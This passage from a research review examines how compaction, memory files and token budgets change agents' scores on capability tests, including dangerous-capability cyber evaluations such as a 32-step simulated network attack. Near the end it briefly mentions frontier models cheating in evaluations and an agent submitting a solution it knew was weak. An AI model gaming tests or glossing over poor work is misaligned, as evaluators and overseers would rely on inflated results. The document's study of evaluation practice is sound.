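The notes must mostly have repeated text that the model was already reading, because the plain loop sent it the conversation history at every turn and Khanal and colleagues describe no truncation or compaction. The history was also short, because each run had a limit of 120,000 input tokens. If the limit covers everything the model reads over the whole run, as the wording suggests, an agent whose history grows by 1,000 tokens a turn reaches it at turn 15, with a history of only 15,000 tokens. Even if the limit applies to each turn separately, the history never exceeded 120,000 tokens.

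Khanal and colleagues suggest that saving notes used up steps and that the growing scratchpad took up context. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the limit covers the whole run, and each note adds 200 tokens to the history and another 200 to the instructions. An agent that saves a note every third turn would then get about 11 turns of work on the task instead of 15.

The agents' step limit is less clear. The paper's protocol description gives a limit of 50 steps, but its list of settings gives 70, to leave room above the 60 that the longest tasks might need. With a limit of 50, an agent could run out of steps on some of those tasks even without taking notes. Most tasks need far fewer steps, and a successful run on one of the long software tasks typically takes 15 to 25, so the token limit seems more likely than the step limit to explain the losses. The scaffold also aborted any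 run that repeated the same tool call three times within six steps, which would stop an agent that kept saving the same note.

Notes can be useful even when nothing has left the context window, because a model may stop using something it read much earlier. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests a helper agent that maintains a bank of facts and reminds the working agent of one when it seems relevant. These reminders helped when they brought back something the working agent had seen but was no longer using. One variant showed the working agent the whole bank at every step, much as Khanal and colleagues' scaffold did. Its results were "competitive but less balanced", so inserting notes at every turn is not always harmful.

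The data from Khanal and colleagues support the claim that a scratchpad is a bad addition for an agent that can still see its whole history and has few turns to spare. They present the data as strong evidence against simple scratchpads on long tasks in general, which is too broad. A capability test that allows tens of millions of tokens and several compactions creates almost the opposite conditions.

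### Memory files in long games

*AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on agents that would otherwise forget earlier parts of their task. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, and played three games: Crafter, a survival game of up to 2,000 steps; MiniHack, a set of puzzles and fights of up to 100 steps each; and NetHack, a dungeon game that can last 100,000 steps. In the baseline condition, the model had no files and saw only its 16 most recent observations.

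In the memory condition, the agent had a folder of text files and went through two stages at each step. It first decided whether to record the result of its last action. It then searched or read its files and chose the next action. Wu and colleagues improved this agent in two phases:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read complete records of games, looked for points where the scaffold had caused a failure, and rewrote the code, the prompts and the layout of the files. Wu and colleagues kept a revision only if it raised the average score.
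2. They then trained a second copy of the model to manage the files, using good memory decisions from the agent's own earlier games. The original model still chose the game actions.

The table gives the percentage of progress through each game, with standard errors.

| Agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 16 observations | 19.6 ± 3.5 | 2.5 ± 2.5 | 0.00 |
| Last 16 observations, reasoning written out | 17.3 ± 2.7 | 10.0 ± 4.7 | 0.00 |
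| Memory files, first version | 25.0 ± 5.5 | 7.5 ± 4.2 | 0.42 ± 0.37 |
| Memory files, rewritten scaffold | 47.3 ± 2.1 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 1.57 ± 0.35 |
| Memory files, rewritten scaffold and training | 51.4 ± 3.8 | 30.0 ± 7.3 | 1.85 ± 0.44 |

The gains of two to four times that Wu and colleagues report come from comparing the last row with the third, and the agents in both rows have memory files. The first three rows include agents with and without files, and the differences between them are small enough to be chance. On MiniHack, the first agent with files solved 3 of 40 attempts, while the agent that wrote out its reasoning but had no files solved 4.

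Nearly all the improvement came from rewriting the scaffold. Training added about one standard error or less on each game, and its 2.5-point gain on MiniHack equals one extra success in 40 attempts. Training also changed how the model used its files. While recording events on NetHack, the untrained model wrote to memory 4.66 times for every search, compared with 1.31 times for the trained model.

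Some of the revisions concerned memory. The first NetHack agent kept logging the same map squares, so Opus 4.6 introduced a format with one entry per coordinate. After this and other changes, the agent's memory grew by 6 characters a step instead of 138. Redundant writes fell by 68 to 83 percent across the three games. But many revisions helped with the game itself. The Crafter scaffold gained a list of crafting rules and began blocking attempts to build things without the right materials. The MiniHack scaffold directed the agent towards the goal staircase when it was visible, and the NetHack scaffold directed its agent to take any adjacent downward staircase.

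Wu and colleagues did not test the memory revisions without the game hints, so it is unclear how much the improved memory contributed. They also chose which revisions to keep by replaying the same game seeds they used for their final scores, only five games in the case of NetHack. This probably inflates the gains, though it can hardly explain all of the 22-point gain on Crafter.

### Which kinds of memory help?

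Many memory systems are more elaborate than a notes file, and extract facts, distil lessons or link records into a graph. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the papers that introduced several of the best-known systems tested them mainly on questions about long conversations, not on tasks in which the agent has to act. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these systems in the same agent on tasks that require action. In the main test, the agent is a courier in a simulated city and has to choose orders, meet deadlines and keep its electric scooter charged. Its score is its hourly profit in dollars, averaged over three runs.

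They conclude that memory "helps only when it is structured". With GPT-5 mini and a standard agent loop, profit rose from 8.54 to 30.67 when they replaced the basic memory with MemoryBank, which stores raw records, summaries of experience and general lessons. In one run, a delivery left the scooter with 12 percent of its battery. MemoryBank then stored advice to avoid finishing deliveries with 15 percent battery or less and to keep 300 metres of range in reserve, and the agent charged the scooter before taking another order.

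The baseline agent in this comparison also had a basic memory, a running record of recent steps. The record was poor because each entry repeated the full instructions and the city map. In one run with this memory, GPT-5 mini set off to collect an order due in 4 minutes, although collecting and delivering it would have taken more than 7. Chen and colleagues think the repeated text kept the model from doing the arithmetic. GPT-5 read about 41,000 tokens per step with the basic memory and about 13,000 with MemoryBank, so part of any gain from MemoryBank may come from removing repeated text.

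The detailed results are much more mixed than the headline result. The table shows hourly profit for five models with the standard agent loop. ChatDB stores the history in a searchable database, SimpleMem compresses it into short searchable texts, DynamicCheatsheet keeps a short list of tips, and OpenClaw stores learned policies and lessons.

| Model | Basic | ChatDB | SimpleMem | DynamicCheatsheet | MemoryBank | OpenClaw |
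|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.4 | 40.9 | 34.0 | 53.2 | 44.5 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.5 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.0 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 36.8 | 26.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.6 | 28.9 | 21.5 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.6 | 19.8 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 |

The five richer memory systems were each tested with five models, and they beat the basic one in 13 of the 25 pairings. All five helped GPT-5, none helped Gemini 3 Flash, and each model did best with a different memory system. Three runs per pairing are too few to trust every ranking, but a tester who chose one of these systems because it helped GPT-5 could easily lower another model's score.

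The headline rise from 8.54 to 30.67 may be correct, but the paper's detailed results don't confirm it. In the detailed table for GPT-5 mini, MemoryBank does worse than the basic memory, but the profits are identical to those in the table for Qwen3.5-9B. A third table also lists these numbers under Qwen3.5-9B, so they are probably in the GPT-5 mini table by mistake.

Training affects whether a model can use structured memory, as it did with compaction in the previous section. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on the courier task in two ways. After standard reinforcement learning, it earned 5.62 with the basic memory and between 4.03 and 5.02 with three structured ones. After training in which it summarised its history every eight actions, it earned 5.83 with the basic memory and between 6.57 and 8.27 with the same three structured ones.

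How memory is organised still seems to matter for much stronger models. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored lower when a plain chronological log, searched by matching text, replaced the memory's index. Both also scored lower without the reusable procedures the agent had written for itself.

### The agent may already be taking notes

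The game and courier agents could keep records only in the memory that researchers gave them. Most agents in capability tests have a command line, so they can keep notes in ordinary files without a memory tool. The agent in Khanal and colleagues' plain loop had the same tools for writing files and running commands as the scratchpad version, so it could have kept notes from the first turn.

If an agent can already save notes, an experiment that gives it a memory tool measures only the effect of what the tool adds, which is mainly an instruction to take notes and, in some designs, their automatic insertion into the context. If the score doesn't change, notes may be useless for the task, or the agent may already have been taking them without the tool.

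Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *PRO-LONG* that an agent without a memory tool can still keep its own notes. They tested coding agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules the agent has to work out by experimenting. Their baseline agent had no memory beyond what it wrote for itself, but it had a workspace and a command line, and it relied heavily on notes and copies of the game board that it saved in the workspace.

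Fox and colleagues then had the scaffold log every action, the agent's plan and the resulting board in a file that the agent could search with its own code. The log raised scores by an average of 18 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Agents that could take notes had evidently failed to save much of what they needed. With a complete log, an agent doesn't have to guess in advance which details will matter later. For example, Fable 5 replayed its logged actions through its own simulation of a game to check whether its theory of the rules predicted the boards it had seen. Once agents had the log, extra tools for writing notes added little.

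A saved history did not help the agents in Salle and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because most of their progress was already in files. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the past boards are the only evidence about the rules. The format of the history may also matter. Each entry in Fox and colleagues' log starts with the action number, level and score, so the agent can, for example, search for the moments when the score changed.

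A tester who wants to measure how much notes help would have to stop the agent from keeping any, which is hard in a cyber test. Removing the file-writing tool isn't enough, because the agent can still write to a file with a shell command. A read-only disk would prevent that, but it would also block the scripts the agent needs to write for its attacks. If the agent can write scripts, it can leave notes in their comments or even in their file names. The tester could delete everything except the files the task requires at each compaction, but this would also destroy half-finished work, so a lower score would not show how much the notes alone had helped.

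### When notes help, hurt or make no difference

Notes help when the agent would otherwise lose information it needs and can't easily get back. The run has to be long enough for text to leave the context window, or at least for the model to stop using it, and the information can't be in a file the agent can reopen. An attack on a large practice network seems to fit, because much of what the agent learns, such as which passwords worked on which machines, appears only in command output. None of the studies in this section tested such a task, so this is an inference from games and simulated deliveries.

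Notes have to be short and organised enough for the agent to find the right one. Wu and colleagues' first memory files gave the agent a place to store information but barely improved scores, because the agent filled them with duplicates. Strong models may need less help with this than Qwen2.5-32B did, but the gains from Fox and colleagues' log suggest that even recent models are bad at choosing what to write down.

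Notes hurt performance when they use up turns or tokens the agent needs for the work, which is most likely when limits are tight and the full history is still in context. They can also hurt if they fill the context with repetition, or if the model is used to a different format from training. The courier results suggest that problems with format are hard to predict from a model's general strength, since Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as GPT-5 with the basic memory and worse with every alternative.

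On short tasks, notes usually make little difference. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5 mini on ten grid puzzles with a limit of 100 steps. It solved four with the basic memory and between two and five with the structured ones. Notes should also make little difference on longer tasks if the agent's progress is in its files, if a good compaction summary already includes what the notes would contain, or if the agent takes notes without prompting. A tester who switches on a memory tool and sees no change can often tell these cases apart by checking the transcripts to see whether the scaffold ever removed history and whether the agent without the tool was writing notes anyway.

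## How do long runs change the measured level of dangerous capability?

Compaction and notes can affect a score only if runs last long enough to need them. Until recently, testers had little reason to allow such long runs, because older models tended to lose track of their situation or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that this changed with models released around November 2025.

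### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

UK AISI and Irregular each tested models from November 2025 or earlier on a subset of their private cyber tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system. They set limits far above the usual ones. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI used compaction to let agents run that long, and Irregular did something similar.

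Both older and newer models scored higher with larger token budgets, and the newer models gained more. Agents solved about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The suite UK AISI used in later work has 71 tasks, so 8 percent is probably six tasks at most, and the share could easily change with more runs. Still, a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

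Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At the same rate, reaching 55 percent would take 1.25 billion tokens, so testers can't find such a model's limit by raising the budget slightly.

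The average run at UK AISI cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which seems affordable for a government institute or an AI company.

Irregular also proposes a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, then falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks, and they suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget. An attacker would get the best value at that budget, but testing there could miss tasks that agents solve late,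 so a tester who wants to know the most a model can do would need a larger budget.

### Seven benchmarks and one success curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether the same thing happens outside cyber. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions. They also reused UK AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks, the 71-task suite and The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network). This brought the total to 12 models.

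Every condition used compaction, which started when the history passed 130,000 tokens. Each model ran five times per task and condition and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The cyber runs all had correctness feedback, which seems reasonable because an attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked.

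McFadyen and colleagues report results as a success curve, which gives the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens. For run *i* on a pass-or-fail task, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the agent ever gives a correct answer and 0 if it never does, and let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens it has used when it first does so. The curve for that run is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

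The curve for a benchmark is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs. Suppose three of an agent's five runs succeed, at 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens. The curve is 0 up to 3 million tokens, 20 percent from there to 12 million, 40 percent from there to 40 million, and 60 percent after that. It can't fall, because a run in which the agent finds the right answer still counts as a success if the agent later changes its answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates were lower on most benchmarks.

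The curve also uses the first 2.5 million tokens of a 50-million-token run to estimate performance under a 2.5-million-token limit. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, warns that the two may differ because an agent can choose a different strategy if it knows its token limit. An agent with plenty of tokens might explore more at first, so the curve would understate what it can achieve under a low limit and overstate the gain from raising that limit. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

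The table shows the average gain across models from a typical published budget to the largest budget tested. Where published budgets vary, the starting point is the highest.

| Benchmark | Starting budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
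| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath average covers only 12 tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents gained 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, so nearly half of the larger gain may depend on telling agents when an answer is wrong.

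A small gain may mean that a run ended early, not that the agent worked for millions of tokens without progress. The scaffold ended a run when another model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. On HealthBench, at least 99.5 percent of runs ended this way, so agents almost never used the full 10 million tokens. The result shows that this scaffold couldn't elicit better performance from the models, but a different one might.

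For the cyber benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues instead checked whether the curve was still rising at the largest budget. They divided the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 to convert it to points per tenfold increase in tokens, and counted anything below 1 point as a plateau. On the 71-task suite, all ten models were still above this threshold at 50 million tokens. But the threshold is very low, since with 355 runs per model, two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would be enough to pass it.

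The comparison between models is better evidence that budgets matter in cyber. Newer models solved more of the 71 tasks in at least two of five runs, and solved them more consistently. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. Tests with a small fixed token budget therefore tend to understate new models' capabilities more than old models', which is a serious problem when the tests are mainly meant to assess new models before release.

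*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off after some number of tokens in every release period it examined. This suggests that testers shouldn't assume the logarithmic pattern in the cyber results continues indefinitely, since a curve can keep rising past 50 million tokens and still flatten later.

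### Why the software gains differ

In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. The tasks came from the same two benchmarks on which McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Most of the difference comes from the starting budgets. The July comparison starts at 1 million tokens, whereas the table above starts at 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. At those budgets, agents had already made most of the gain. Terminal-Bench limits time instead of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that agents would use 7.3 million tokens under its longest limit of 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, and the shortest, 10 minutes, corresponds to just under 1 million tokens. For most Terminal-Bench tasks, the July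 starting point is therefore closer than 7.3 million to what published tests allow.

The 25 percent also appears to be a relative increase. UK AISI gives a similar figure, about 22 percent, for mathematics and academic tasks. On FrontierMath, the June paper's gain of 11.7 points raised the average from about 51 to 62.5 percent, which is a relative increase of 23 percent. If the software figure works the same way, it corresponds to roughly 13 points. A software test limited to 1 million tokens would then understate performance by about that much, while one limited to 16 million would miss almost nothing.

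### Time horizons and a 20-hour attack

The July study also estimated how the token budget affects the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time on UK AISI's cyber suite, known as its 80 percent time horizon. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

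The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A time horizon that doubled every four months on the low-budget trend would double every two and a half months on the high-budget one.

Part of the explanation is that long tasks take more tokens. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, UK AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Tokens rose nearly in proportion to time, though individual tasks varied a lot. A token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the agent is making good progress on them.

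Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates inference scaling, where spending more tokens on the same task gives a better result, from the fact that larger tasks take more tokens. An agent that writes a program has to output at least a concise version of the code, so a larger program takes more tokens however capable the agent is. This is a reason to give agents large token budgets in dangerous capability tests. If a cyber task needs 20 million tokens of ordinary work, failure at 2.5 million is weak evidence that the model can't do it.

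The 14-hour estimate is much less reliable than the four-hour one. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. UK AISI could not then calculate time horizons for runs without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the newest models succeeded too often. The July method can produce an estimate, but 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond the longest task.

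The two-hour figure also fits poorly with the strongest models' results. With only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all six of the longest tasks in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every run. The two-hour figure is probably a point on a trend line fitted to several models, not a measurement of the best one. The rise from 40 minutes to four hours is stronger evidence because both figures lie within the range of task lengths.

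The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a separate measurement by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens. This increase is also large, though the hours aren't directly comparable because they are a 50 percent horizon on a different set of tasks. The independent result is valuable because UK AISI's publications from March, June and July share much of their cyber data.

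The Last Ones tests a longer operation of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attacks. With 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

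In the July study, no model completed the attack with a budget under 30 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million would have shown only partial progress, and a developer might have concluded that the model could not complete such an attack. But the simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off security alerts.

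It is unclear whether 100 million tokens is enough to show the most these models can do. UK AISI found in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off before that limit, at a high average that was still short of all 32 steps.

Successes late in a run also need to be checked for cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff review transcripts by hand for all of the institute's published capability evaluations to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the results.

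### Was it the memory or the budget?

These studies don't show how much memory contributed. UK AISI's March study used compaction, which lets a model keep working after its history grows too long, and McFadyen and colleagues used it in every run of their main experiment. Neither study tested a large token budget without compaction, so the results show what a model achieves with both. UK AISI acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

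More tokens also mean more compaction, so the two effects grow together along the curve. By the arithmetic in the first section's illustration, an agent that adds *a* tokens per turn has read about *H*²/(2*a*) tokens in total when its history reaches length *H*. The table applies this formula at 130,000 tokens, where McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold wrote its first summary, and at 200,000 tokens, the smallest context window among their models, where a run without compaction would have to stop.

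| Tokens added per turn | Total tokens read at first summary | Total tokens read when a 200,000-token window fills |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.9 million | 40 million |
| 1,000 | 8.5 million | 20 million |
| 2,000 | 4.2 million | 10 million |
| 5,000 | 1.7 million | 4 million |

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the agent summarises its history only if its turns average more than about 3,400 tokens. With 50 million, it may summarise several times. The estimated rise from two to 14 hours could therefore come partly from comparing agents that haven't yet needed memory with agents that have relied on it repeatedly.

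A model with a 200,000-token window probably needed some method of shortening its history for many of the late successes. If its turns averaged 2,000 tokens or more, a single run without compaction could not have gone past 10 million tokens, so it could not have solved the tasks that took 10 million to 50 million. But this doesn't show that the content of the summaries helped. Dropping the oldest messages might have worked nearly as well, or the agent might have succeeded by starting again with an empty history.

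With turns of 1,000 tokens, a model with a million-token window could use 50 million tokens while its history grew to only about 316,000. It would not need compaction to continue, although compaction would still let the budget cover more turns. For such models, the larger budget alone might produce much of the gain.

McFadyen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence by comparing one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. On Terminal-Bench, ten separate runs of 1 million tokens each solved 72.0 percent of tasks between them, compared with 65.7 percent for one run of 10 million. The ten runs had no memory of each other, and few of them would have lasted long enough for compaction. On average, then, fresh starts helped more on this benchmark than being able to continue.

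The newest models seem to benefit more from continuing. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench too. They may make better use of their summaries, but a tenth of the budget may also have been too little for each short run to finish a hard task. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison for the cyber benchmarks, where it would be most useful.

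*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares continuing a run with starting again over a wider range of budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using four agent systems and four benchmarks. It measures progress in Elo points, which rate solutions by how often one beats another. If an agent makes ten independent attempts and keeps the best, that one should beat a single fresh attempt ten times out of 11, which corresponds to a gain of 400 points. Single long runs kept improving, but by the largest budgets all four systems were gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At those budgets, fresh attempts would have added more than continuing, provided the agent could tell which attempt was best.

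The cyber results therefore prove neither that agents need better memory tools nor that tokens alone are enough. The controlled comparisons of compaction methods described earlier come closer to isolating the effect of memory, but they didn't use dangerous tasks. A later section describes an experiment that could separate the effects of memory and tokens.

### AI research and biology

Developers also test whether models can do AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could make other risks arrive sooner. The evidence on long runs here is mixed. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that try to improve another language model through further training. When improving the model at school mathematics, the agents made about 90 percent of their gains in the first half of their token budget, and the last 11 million or so tokens added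 only 2.1 points. On a coding benchmark, they gained 51.8 points in the first half and 9.8 in the second.

On harder goals, the agents' performance plateaued. They spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. Better memory might not help much, since a record of earlier work could keep an agent on its first plan as easily as it could show that the plan had failed.

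METR staff have argued that benchmarks understate what models can do in AI research. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that some models stop after an average of two to four hours on PostTrainBench, although the test allows ten, and that longer runs tend to score higher. On PaperBench, the human researchers had four times as long as the agents they were compared with. These are good reasons to suspect under-elicitation, but they don't show how much higher the scores would otherwise be.

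The same post describes a clearer result from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Scores within a single attempt usually levelled off, but the best score kept rising as METR allowed more attempts. This is compatible with agents sticking to their first strategy, because a new attempt may begin with a better one. The best-documented gains from larger budgets in AI research therefore come from repeated attempts, which don't require the agent to remember anything.

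Comparable evidence for biology is missing. UK AISI's list of publications includes two biology studies from October 2026, one on filtering training data and one on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, but none on token budgets in biology. The nearest substitute in the work above is HealthBench, which measures the quality of medical advice, not the ability to cause harm.

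UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their work, for example by running code, and may help less when feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. If so, long runs would raise scores more on computational biology tasks than on advice about laboratory work, where the agent can't see whether the experiment succeeded. This is only a guess, and a biology tester who relied on the cyber results could easily set a budget that is far too small or waste millions of tokens.

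## What do current evaluation rules and practices allow?

The main published rules call for thorough elicitation, and some mention scaffolds or long tasks, but they let testers choose almost any kind of memory, including compaction, notes and retrieval, even for runs of tens of millions of tokens. The choice therefore depends largely on which scaffold a team already uses and what its software does by default.

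### METR's minimum requirement

METR's 2024 guidelines came close to requiring memory. METR asked evaluators to use the "best available scaffolding" and to give agents, at minimum, some way to manage long tasks within context limits. It did not specify a method, so truncation would have qualified. But it expected AI companies to have much better agents than its published baseline agents, and it named better management of context length as a likely improvement.

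An evaluator with several versions of an agent had to use the best one. It could run them all and take the highest score, or run a few and explain why those would probably do best. METR wanted evaluators to improve their agents on a development set, a group of practice tasks kept separate from the test set used for the final score, and then declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. A team whose runs kept ending because the context window was full could hardly have made that declaration in good faith if it had never tried compaction.

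METR now searches among a few existing scaffolds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for its time horizon measurements:

1. Researchers try the new model on a small development set and choose a scaffold. The candidates include two general ones, ReAct and Triframe, and two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.
2. They fix spurious failures, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, up to a token and time limit. This takes about 1,000 runs.
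3. They look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens.

This procedure may miss the best memory setting if the development tasks are too short to fill the context window. A scaffold with good compaction will then score no better than one without it, and the researchers will have no reason to prefer it.

### Simple loops against commercial coding agents

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that these two coding agents did not beat a research group's scaffold, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, even though companies put a lot of work into their coding agents.

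ReAct is the plain loop from the first section. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start helper agents to search code or plan. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

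METR compared time horizons by repeatedly resampling its data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, almost an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Earlier checks with three other models also found no major gains from the commercial agents.

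The transcripts suggest some reasons. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model avoids unticking items on a list. GPT-5 with Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user. Companies design these products for people who check in on the work, but nobody does so in METR's tasks. The most polished scaffold on the market may therefore not be the strongest for an unattended test.

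The comparison is weak evidence about memory because the scaffolds differ in many ways and the token budgets were modest, at 8 million per run for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. If those budgets count tokens again each time the agent rereads them, the formula in the previous section implies that an agent adding 1,000 tokens per turn would end with a history of about 126,000 tokens under the Opus 4.5 budget and 179,000 under the GPT-5 budget. Many runs may have ended before the agent needed compaction.

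METR also gave Opus 4.5 with Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed. A shortage of tokens alone probably didn't limit performance on these tasks, but few of them are very long. METR warns that its current suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter replying on METR's behalf agrees that the small number of long tasks is a "real problem". We therefore can't confidently extend the result to a 20-hour network attack that no model has completed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

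METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold better than GPT-5 does. The post's author doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon. A somewhat smaller gain would still be large enough to affect a safety decision.

### UK AISI's protocol and software

The UK AI Security Institute standardised its elicitation experiments in 2025. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, choose a type of analysis and keep test data separate. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. They also have to fix egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help.

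The institute's examples of elicitation include a command line, internet access, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds and groups of agents that criticise each other. The examples do not include compaction or notes, but both would count as parts of a scaffold. Under this protocol, a memory tool is another change to test against the baseline. The institute takes such changes seriously because, by its account, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. It also uses elicitation experiments to study what malicious actors with different skills and resources could get from a model.

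The protocol leaves researchers free to choose, but by default the Inspect software's standard agent has no memory tool and stops when the context window is full. UK AISI recommends automatic compaction for most uses and suggests truncation or clearing for short and medium-length tasks. When compaction is on, several less visible defaults can affect a score.

Inspect looks up the size of a model's context window in a built-in list. If the model isn't listed, Inspect prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens. Compaction would then start at 115,200 tokens, which is less than an eighth of a million-token window. Models that testers receive before release seem especially likely to be missing from the list. Some models can lose a large part of their score when compaction starts early, as GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench results showed.

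By default, Inspect also keeps the standing instructions and the opening task message when it writes a summary or drops old messages. So an instruction not to attack certain machines would survive if the tester put it in either place, unlike the rules in the ProgramBench experiment. A provider's compaction service compresses the conversation in its own format, so a tester who uses one should check separately that the rules survive.

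Agents also don't always get a warning to save notes before compaction. When a memory tool is available, Inspect gives the warning by default under automatic compaction, even if it uses the provider's service. If the tester selects that service directly, the warning is off. Two teams could therefore report the same model, compaction service and memory tool when only one team's agent was warned.

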